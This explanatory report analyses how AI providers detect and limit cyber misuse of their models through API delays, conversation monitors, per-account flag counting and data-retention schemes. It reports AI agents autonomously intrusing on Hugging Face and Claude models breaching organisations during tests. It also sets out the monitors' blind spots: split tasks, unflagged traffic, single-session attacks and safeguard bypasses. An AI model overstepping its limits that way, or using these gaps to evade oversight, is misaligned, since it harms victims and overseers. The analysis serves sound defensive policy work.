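No one told the agents to target Hugging Face, and models did all the work of the attack. It therefore involved more autonomy than any of the criminal or espionage cases, though against a single organisation. It also did not use a customer channel. The attack could still have happened if OpenAI had closed its API, checked every customer's identity and kept the models off general release, because developers test models before releasing them. The safeguards that might have prevented it were isolation of the test environment and monitoring of the agents inside it.

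Anthropic disclosed a related failure at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

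### Whether API gating would have applied

In most of these cases the attackers gained scale and speed. They also gained some skill, most clearly in writing software and, by 2026, in finding new flaws. The gain in scale supports the concern about volume, but the attackers achieved it in several ways, and an API restriction would have affected only some of them. The table covers the broadest restriction, in which a provider closes its API to everyone.

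| Case | Likely effect of closing the API |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002 and the 2025 extortion case | None if the attackers used Claude Code on subscriptions; substantial if they used API keys |
| Firewall campaign | Probably small, since scripts did the repetitive work |
| PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY | The malware would have lost Gemini |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Temporary, since others could host the same open-weight model |
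| GTG-50029 | The attacker's stolen keys would have been useless |
| DeepSeek campaign | None, unless DeepSeek itself had closed access and the attacker had no copy of the model |
| Hugging Face intrusion | None |

No provider is likely to withdraw API access to models that thousands of companies already depend on. In 2026, OpenAI briefly delayed API access to a new model but left older ones available. Delaying new models would have prevented few, if any, of the recorded attacks, because where investigators identified the model, it was nearly always one the attackers could already buy or download. Conditions on existing access, such as requiring approved network addresses, would have done more to stop attackers from using stolen keys.

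The record also can't show how many attackers a delay has deterred. Providers report only the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. Anthropic sees Claude traffic and Google sees Gemini traffic, but neither can see a model running on an attacker's own computer. Outside investigators found the firewall campaign, the DeepSeek campaign, exploit_agent and the Hunt.io server because someone, or an AI system, had left files exposed. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record, and they may use different channels and succeed more often.

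## What a provider can detect and stop in API traffic

The record of attacks depends partly on how well providers detect them. An API provider sees only the requests and the model's responses, and must use these to distinguish attackers from security staff, who often send much the same requests.

### A topic classifier, then a reasoning model

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes a two-stage conversation monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a prompt or response relates to cybersecurity. If it does, the classifier passes it to a slower model, which reasons about the content and assigns it to a category of cyber behaviour in OpenAI's threat taxonomy.

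OpenAI's taxonomy has three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that an attacker could conceivably exploit. A programmer checking her own shop's login code would normally fall here. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and the use of agents to search for vulnerabilities, as long as nobody steals or damages anything. Harmful actions include stealing data or passwords from someone else's system and running malware on it. Depending on the category and the product, OpenAI can block the content, send the user to a weaker model or record a signal against the account.

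The reasoning model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published in October 2025 for other developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* (2025) explains that such a model takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI can therefore change the rules by editing the policy. A conventional classifier learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing them usually requires retraining it.

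Reasoning takes more time and computing power, which is presumably why OpenAI runs a fast classifier first. OpenAI also acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than reasoning on complex risks.

The reasoning model checks only the content that the topic classifier flags. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity-related content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, so up to a tenth of that content could pass without further checks. The classifier probably misses a smaller share of dangerous content, because a request for a working exploit is easier to recognise as cybersecurity-related than a routine question about passwords.

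For GPT-5.5, the monitor also blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the chaining of several exploits, unless the user belongs to Trusted Access for Cyber, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### What the test figures measure

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled. It reported recall, the share of dangerous content that the monitor flags, and precision, the share of flagged content that is dangerous.

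| GPT-5.3-Codex, hard cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

At these rates, the monitor would catch 888 of 1,000 dangerous responses, miss 112, and flag about 2,800 acceptable ones. OpenAI chose to sometimes block low-risk work in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

OpenAI filled the test with hard cases, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Some cases were attempts that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor, and others were borderline between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Many real requests are more obvious, so the monitor's recall on live traffic is probably higher.

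The monitor's precision on live traffic could be higher or lower than in the test. Borderline cases produce more false alarms than everyday requests do, which lowers precision in the test. But the test probably also contained a much larger share of dangerous content than live traffic does, which raises precision. If attackers are rare enough, the second effect will be much larger than the first, and most of what the monitor flags in practice will be innocent.

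The system card also gives a figure above 99.9% for the monitor. This figure measures system reliability (presumably how often the monitor runs when it should), not accuracy.

OpenAI also had testers look for dangerous content that the reasoning model failed to block. They spent 2,151 hours and filed 279 reports. Experts confirmed 132 of these, about one for every 16 hours of testing. OpenAI concluded that the model still needed hardening against deliberate attack.

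AISI got past the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours and those of GPT-5.5 in six. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI responded that such techniques are hard to find and that anyone who finds one still faces detection and enforcement. OpenAI updated the safeguards for GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says this version blocked every serious technique OpenAI had verified in its own campaigns with outside testers.

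### When attackers are rare

OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.3-Codex depends on picking out a few attackers from a very large number of users. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor has 90% recall and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of innocent sessions. (These figures are invented, and the monitor is better than anything OpenAI's test demonstrates.)

| | Sessions | Flagged |
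|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

About one in 112 flagged sessions is malicious. At ten minutes per session, one full-time reviewer would need about 210 working days to check all the flagged sessions, and an attack that takes a few hours would be over long before then.

A monitor with perfect recall would flag all 100 malicious sessions instead of 90, but precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false alarm rate fell to a tenth of its original level, the provider would have about 1,000 innocent sessions to review, and 8% of the flagged sessions would be malicious. For half of the flagged sessions to be malicious, the monitor could raise only about nine false alarms per million innocent sessions.

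The provider could automatically block every flagged session without reviewing it. That may be acceptable if 10,000 innocent users each lose one answer and can rephrase the question, but not if they lose their accounts. OpenAI lists false alarms among the risks that remain after its safeguards, because they pile up for reviewers and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

### Adding up signals for each account

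A provider can make the same monitor much more useful by counting flags per account. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and all 100 malicious sessions come from five of them. In this example, the provider reviews an account only after three flags.

An innocent account has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering three false alarms in 20 sessions, so reviewers would see fewer than one innocent account on average. Each attacker would trigger about 18 flags. The reviewers would examine five or six accounts instead of 10,090 sessions, and nearly all of those accounts would belong to attackers.

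The result is this good only because the example spreads false alarms evenly across accounts. In practice, a penetration tester may set off the monitor every day. Suppose all 10,000 false alarms come from 500 security workers, because the monitor flags all 20 of each worker's sessions. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but 505 accounts now pass the threshold, and only five belong to attackers. Counting flagged sessions doesn't separate security workers from attackers, because both do similar things. Knowing in advance who the security workers are helps, which is one reason to combine monitoring with identity vetting.

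OpenAI keeps a count for each account and sends some accounts to expert reviewers, who consider how much harm the activity could do and what the user seems to intend. From its study of severe attacks, OpenAI concluded that it should assess the risk of whole operations or campaigns rather than single actions.

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI can respond in steps. It may watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, or remove the account's access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. In the worst cases, it suspends or bans the account. A mild response to weak evidence does little damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

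Counting flags per account works best against attackers who need many sessions. Even if the monitor flagged only 5% of an attacker's sessions, someone who ran 1,000 would receive about 50 flags, while someone who needed a single session to build one valuable exploit would receive at most one. Account enforcement therefore supports opening the API under monitoring where the main danger is mass attacks on small targets. It doesn't adequately address the concern of people who want to withhold a model because one session could do enormous damage.

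Enforcement can also come too late for the early victims, as it did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

### Many users behind one customer

A single API account may carry traffic from thousands of people. If a company sells a code-checking tool to 20,000 programmers and each of them runs 20 sessions, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per session would produce about 400 flags on the company's account, even if every programmer were using the tool legitimately.

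If one programmer is an attacker, he adds about 18 more flags. The total from honest traffic would vary by about 20 from one period to the next by chance, so his flags would not be noticeable in the total. If the provider could tell the programmers apart, the attacker would be easy to find, because he would have about 18 flags while the average honest programmer had 0.02.

Safety identifiers let OpenAI make that comparison by counting the flags for each programmer. They are only as reliable as the customer's sign-up checks, because OpenAI cannot independently confirm that each identifier belongs to a different person. They also do not protect against a hostile customer, though OpenAI would at least have that customer's account and payment record.

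For GPT-5.5's API release, OpenAI wrote that it was making further arrangements with customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or serve programmers. In some cases, OpenAI keeps content its classifiers flag as a severe risk so that its staff can investigate. In others, it and the customer share threat intelligence instead. Nothing changed for most customers, who do little cybersecurity work.

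These arrangements suggest that one difference between ChatGPT and an API is access to evidence. OpenAI can usually look at the ChatGPT conversation that triggered an alarm, but with a business customer it may first have to negotiate the right to keep the conversation.

### The `cyber_policy` error

When OpenAI suspends a customer's API access over suspicious activity, requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, so the customer's software can distinguish a suspension from an ordinary fault such as an overloaded server.

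If the customer uses safety identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned instead of the whole organisation, and says it does so after human review and warnings. Suspensions apparently last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. A company whose product could go offline for a week because of one user has a strong reason to use identifiers.

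For organisations with Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI also classifies each request individually and may reject a suspicious one with the same `cyber_policy` error, even if the organisation has not reached the threshold for suspension. OpenAI probably does this because it keeps none of these customers' prompts or outputs to review later.

When the model sends its answer piece by piece, an error can arrive partway through. A person would notice that the answer had stopped, but an unattended program needs instructions for that case, or it may treat an incomplete repair as finished.

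### Zero Data Retention and divided tasks

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026), OpenAI normally keeps API logs, which can include customer content, for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Zero data retention (ZDR) is an exception that customers have to apply for. Some API features do not work with ZDR, and OpenAI reserves the right to declare particular models ineligible.

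Banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention because their prompts may contain financial records, patients' data or confidential advice. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises them that its staff cannot review their content, except for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report.

OpenAI can still count flags for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Its thresholds apply to these customers too, so it evidently keeps some record that a request looked suspicious. But it cannot reread a flagged session to check whether the flag was false, or review requests that seemed harmless when they arrived.

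Losing those harmless-looking requests matters most when an attacker splits a task across sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of several conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. In February, OpenAI had already listed split tasks among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and called the problem under-studied.

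Suppose an attacker's task consists of 20 requests, each innocuous enough that the monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging it. The attacker would receive one flag on average and have about an 8% chance of reaching a threshold of three. Lowering the threshold to one would catch the attacker 64% of the time, but it would also catch the thousands of innocent users with a single false alarm. A system that could read all 20 requests together might recognise the attack without a change in threshold, but this would require storing the requests.

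### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic decided to store API traffic itself, keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule also covered business customers who were used to zero data retention. Those who could not accept it could stay on earlier Claude models with their existing settings.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, says that attackers divide tasks between sessions and accounts and steal business customers' credentials. It adds that a provider has trouble noticing the theft unless it can compare current traffic with what is normal for that customer.

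Attackers have used stolen keys often enough to make the second reason convincing. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys to attack European parties and media did so for a month, so a 30-day record could have held nearly the whole campaign. If an attacker worked slowly over half a year, such a record would hold only part of the evidence at any one time.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations, and automated systems search them. If those systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

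Many customers still objected to the data retention policy. Anthropic had expected this. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's warning that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the policy stayed unpopular even after Anthropic said it would not apply to the latest version of its Opus model.

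OpenAI announced an alternative on 19 August. The next day, CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the data on their own cloud services. CNA's source said that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, so competition with OpenAI may have affected the timing of the news more than the change itself.

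### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic calls the new system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and released an early version on 23 November. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can store them in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

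If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts involved and decides what to do. Anthropic is also alerted but cannot see the data behind the alert. The headline of Metz's report calls this zero data retention, which is misleading because the data is still kept for 30 days, just in a different place.

The storage, the customer's own keys and the fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for the storage.

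Most customers remained under the original rule in late November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule covers every Mythos and Fable model up to version 5.2, both on Anthropic's products and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with full zero data retention in their internal applications while they wait for the new system. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same to their own business customers.

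Under this temporary arrangement, Anthropic lets some organisations use its most capable public model without storing their data, although it had argued that it could not reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data. It still checks each request in real time and can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. These customers are also probably less likely than most to carry out attacks. But someone who stole one of their API keys would face weaker monitoring than the June policy required.

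### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions, but the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is developing a second option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

Automated systems scan the stored content for misuse. They can also detect an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, for example by continuing after being told to stop. When they find a problem, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

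Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it needs some context over time to detect risks. The two companies therefore agreed that checking one request at a time was not enough. In August they disagreed about who should store the evidence, but by November Anthropic had mostly adopted OpenAI's position, at least for large businesses.

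| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Anthropic's systems | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with the customer's keys |
| What the provider gets after a flag | An alert, and the content through approved reviewers | An alert | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
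| State in late November 2026 | Default for Mythos and Fable models | Early version | Small group of companies |

OpenAI calls its system compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), which is accurate in that OpenAI itself retains no readable content, but someone still stores the prompts. A hospital that chose ZDR so that no copy would exist anywhere would have to change its practice under either company's system.

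OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), but by 28 November only a small group of companies had the system, and OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch. ZDR customers who want GPT-6 Cyber generally already need the system.

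It is unclear whether OpenAI published the white paper. Late-November reports on the system's progress do not mention it. Without it, outsiders cannot check how the system links related interactions, how often it raises false alarms or how OpenAI keeps its own staff from seeing the content. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* noted that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

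### Who investigates an alert

False alarms are a bigger problem when the provider cannot see the content. In the example of 10 million sessions, fewer than 1% of the flags were correct, but a reviewer could identify those by reading the sessions. A provider that receives only a category and a severity has to ask the customer about the flag, suspend the customer's access based on it, or wait for more flags. Private Safety Processing may produce far fewer false alarms than in that example because it has more context, but OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate.

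Asking the customer works well if the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's API key, the bank wants to know, and its security team can recognise unfamiliar traffic better than Anthropic or OpenAI can. The large companies that helped design Anthropic's system are mostly in this position, but a small software company may have nobody to read the alerts.

Private storage with alerts sent to the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. The provider can still suspend the account, and a refusal to explain repeated severe alerts would be suspicious. But the provider lacks the direct evidence that let Anthropic reconstruct attacks in detail in its public reports. Checking who customers are before granting them private storage is therefore more important.

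In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research discusses OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data. He thinks it is technically feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verification is the hard part. In his view, zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer. He adds that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, so customers should ask what their provider's system retains.

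On 25 November, Sam Altman announced a closed trial of OpenAI's Private Inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model is processing them. It uses confidential computing, which runs the work in an isolated hardware environment that the machine's operator cannot see into. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, the participants or a launch date.

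A conversation monitor could still work with Private Inference if it ran inside the same sealed environment and sent out only its verdicts. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, argues along these lines in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He proposes combining encryption and confidential computing with remote attestation, which lets customers verify what software a distant machine is running. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a particular problem for a monitor because OpenAI has to revise it whenever testers or attackers find something it misses, and customers would need a way to verify each new version.

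## How long a restriction lasts, and who gains from the time

Delaying access to a new model restricts attackers only until the delay ends. After that, the provider must rely on its other safeguards, such as monitoring its API, which it can continue for as long as it sells access. A delay therefore helps in the long run only if someone uses the time to make lasting improvements, such as building better safeguards or repairing vulnerable software.

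### OpenAI's delays, in days

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API on 24 February 2026, 19 days after subscribers got it. The delay was longer for its predecessor. The table compares five releases.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Public launch | On the API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
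| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

The delays became shorter as the models became more dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that the model was not High but that the company was planning its releases with future models in mind. The model's delay, the longest in the table, may therefore have been partly practice for later models, and it also ran over Christmas and New Year. By September OpenAI was relying on refusals, monitoring and vetted access instead of delays, and it put its first Critical model on the API on launch day.

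Before GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI gave the models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that these partners used the API and Codex while ChatGPT users had to wait, so the API was not what OpenAI restricted. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users.

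The delay was longer for OpenAI's deep research models than for any of these. They reached the API on 24 June 2025, more than four months after the ChatGPT feature launched, but by then OpenAI had retracted its safety explanation for the delay.

### What an attacker lost in 19 days

API customers could use GPT-5.2-Codex while they waited for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the delay denied attackers on the API only the newer model's added capability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex and scored three percentage points higher on CVE-Bench.

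Testers disagreed about how much GPT-5.5 added. OpenAI reports that experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. In AISI's tests, which allowed five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

Nineteen days is still a long time for an automated attack. The invented criminal group needed 20 hours to work through a list of 10,000 small businesses with 500 parallel sessions, so in 19 days it could have worked through 22 such lists. But unless the businesses improve their defences or the provider improves its monitoring during the delay, the group can start on day 20 and get the same results.

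Defenders can also do a lot in that time. In December 2025 Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a recently disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Within a week he had found previously unknown flaws and reported them to React's developers. He used the command-line version of Codex, so withholding a new model from the API would not necessarily have stopped work like his.

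### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI had planned safety identifiers for the API release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but its one-line announcement of that release didn't list what it had changed since the launch. For GPT-5.5 it explained more, including its arrangements with customers who handle a lot of cybersecurity work. It can hardly have negotiated those in a single day, and it said at launch that the work with partners was already under way. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much a provider has prepared.

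OpenAI also made the API better at long unattended jobs while it was holding GPT-5.3-Codex back from it. On 10 February it added a hosted environment where models can run commands, and a way to condense a long session so that a model can keep working. Customers could use both with older models, so OpenAI was evidently restricting one model rather than automation in general.

Some useful protections arrived well after the delay had ended:

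- **26 May:** OpenAI let customers' programs sign in with short-lived tokens, so that they no longer had to store long-lived keys that a thief could reuse.
- **23 June:** It gave customers a dashboard of blocked requests, sorted by safety identifier.
- **10 September:** It let customers set expiry dates on project keys, OpenAI records.

Attackers had been using stolen keys, so the first and third of these may do more against real attacks than the 19 days did.

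Defenders got some help during the delay. Alongside the Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, OpenAI expanded a private test of Aardvark, its security research agent, and worked with maintainers to scan widely used open-source projects for free, including Next.js, another toolkit for building websites. Maintainers do not need API access for OpenAI to scan their code, so this kind of help can continue while the API is closed. However, unless OpenAI made private arrangements, defenders could not spend the $10 million in API credits on GPT-5.3-Codex until 24 February.

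### How soon an open-weight model catches up

Keeping a model off every public channel can last much longer than an API delay, but it protects much less once attackers can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long that takes. The institute tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models with similar results. It measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

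AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others requiring more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a group of attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which each model generally tried ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run.

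| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models for cybersecurity even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on long attacks, a longer lag than AISI's summary gives.

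OpenAI kept GPT-5.3-Codex off the API for 19 days. About four months after the model's launch, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did as well on narrow tasks. The API delay covered roughly a sixth of those four months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who switched would usually lose some capability but could afford many more attempts.

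AISI did not try to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because there were far fewer of them than narrow tasks. When a model got stuck on a network, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The narrow-task result seems fairly robust, because the closest matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

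Other estimates are similar. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months, but for AI in general rather than cybersecurity.

This method measures the lag only for closed models that open ones have already matched. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight developers also took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between August and November. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether they will.

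A newer test gives some reason for doubt. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, with leading American models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The American models averaged about 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models on offensive cyber tasks and could not complete the hardest stages of exploitation.

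A model can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable if the leading models are improving quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model five months behind could handle tasks about 65% as long as the leader could. If the doubling time fell to four months, that figure would fall to 42%. So when models improve faster, restricting the leading ones withholds more ability from attackers, even though the restriction lasts no longer.

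Closed competitors can catch up much faster than open-weight ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to subscribers 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI found the two about equally good at expert-level tasks. But OpenAI monitors how GPT-5.5 is used, which developers can't do when other people run their open-weight models.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders benefit from the months before attackers catch up only if systems are repaired in that time, and so far AI has sped up finding flaws more visibly than repairing them. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only one in seven.

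OpenAI partly credits Codex Security for 3,000 fixes. That is a better measure than a count of flaws found, but the product could have done anything from first reporting a flaw to writing the repair. The figure also counts repairs to code, so it doesn't measure how many computers have them installed.

Defenders who use their early access to scan a program only once may leave flaws that attackers can find with the next model. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that earlier AI testing had missed, according to Help Net Security.

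OpenAI argues that defenders nevertheless have an advantage for now, which is one of its reasons for giving the public broad access. It wrote in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but that this opportunity for defenders "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve".

The claim fits GPT-5.6 Sol's results against well-protected software but is weaker for the small, poorly defended networks that AISI judged Sol able to attack. The advantage also shrank quickly, since OpenAI reported Astra's browser exploit less than two months after GPT-5.6 launched.

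Even while a restriction lasts, the advantage it gives is in what the model can do, and defenders do not automatically benefit. An attacker can also use a model to find flaws and then build the exploit himself.

Installing the fix may well be the slowest step for defenders, and early access to a better model does little for a company that has not installed last year's updates. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report did not need new flaws. AISI builds its simulated networks around weaknesses it considers common in real ones, including outdated software and reused passwords.

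### Five months of lead time

Suppose 10,000 systems share a flaw. Defenders with early access find it, and a patch is ready on the first day. Rivals match the model after five months, and attackers can then find the flaw too. Owners install the patch at a steady pace. (These figures are invented.)

| | Patch reaches 80% in three months | Patch reaches 80% in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Patched after one month | 27% | 9% |
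| Patched when rivals catch up | At least 80% | 44% |
| Systems still exposed then | At most 2,000 | About 5,600 |

Early access protects most systems in time in the first case, but in the second, more than half are still exposed when attackers catch up. If finding the flaw and writing the patch take two months, the fast installers barely reach 80% by the deadline, while the slow ones reach only 27%, leaving about 7,300 systems exposed.

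Lengthening the lead helps less than speeding up installation. With a lead of seven months instead of five, and a patch ready on the first day, the slow installers would reach 62%. If they kept the five-month lead but halved their installation time, they would pass 80%. A provider can do little to speed up a hospital's updates, but governments and software makers can, for example by funding technicians or making updates automatic.

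By the same figures, an extra 19 days would let the fast installers patch another 17% of the systems, and the slow ones about 6%. A one-day delay, like GPT-5.5's, would add less than 1% in either case.

### Why defenders need access during the delay

The example assumes that defenders have the model and attackers do not. If a provider delays the API for everyone and gives defenders no other way to automate their work, the delay mostly postpones the same contest between them.

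Suppose that, using a new model, defenders need 100 days to find and patch a flaw, while attackers need 10 days to exploit it. If both groups get access on the same day, systems are exposed for 90 days. Delaying access by 19 days for everyone makes the exposure start 19 days later but doesn't shorten it. If defenders get access 19 days before attackers, the exposure falls to 71 days. Defenders would need a 90-day head start to avoid it completely.

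OpenAI's delays fell between these cases, because both attackers and defenders could use the new models in Codex. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also placed fewer restrictions on verified defenders at launch, starting in Codex. That gave them a small advantage over unverified users, but they still couldn't do the volume of work that the API allows.

A delay for everyone can still be worthwhile if the provider uses it to finish its safeguards. Better monitoring keeps working after the API opens, so a few weeks spent building it could prevent harm for years. This is a stronger argument for a short delay than the hope that software worldwide will become safer within 19 days. A provider whose safeguards are ready therefore has little reason to delay, which may be why OpenAI stopped delaying.

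Mythos Preview is closer to the favourable case, because Anthropic gave API access only to selected defenders. They had about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with stricter safeguards. That was enough time to find thousands of flaws, but not for maintainers to repair most of the ones Anthropic had reported by late May.

### What a patch gives away

Once a patch is published, defenders need to install it before attackers learn to exploit the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the software before and after the patch to see what changed, and work out how to attack systems that do not have it yet. The attacker can do this with a model that is able to understand the patch, even if that model could not have found the original flaw.

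Models were not always good at working out a flaw from its patch. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed when MacPherson first asked it to do this with the React patch. He found flaws only after guiding it through a series of tests, and they were not the one the patch had fixed. Less than a year later, Google found attackers automating this work with the exploit_agent framework. Anthropic's 31-minute exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw also suggests that owners may have very little time to install a patch.

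In the invented example, attackers may therefore not have to wait five months. If they can work out the flaw from the patch in a day, nearly all 10,000 systems are exposed at the start. A month later, 73% are still exposed if people install the patch quickly, and 91% if they install it slowly. A programme that finds thousands of flaws can therefore increase the danger for people who update slowly, at least for a while.

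Withholding the patches would be worse, because every system would stay vulnerable until someone else found the flaw. Software makers can reduce the risk by installing updates automatically and publishing technical details only after most users have the fix. Open-source projects find it harder to hold back these details, since anyone can read the changed code.

Organisations that run the software they repair gain most from early access. An online shop that finds a flaw in its own login code can fix it on its server the same afternoon, without publishing anything. A cloud company can do the same for millions of customers. A small hospital has to wait for its supplier to issue a patch and then for someone to install it, and attackers may already be studying the patch before it is installed.
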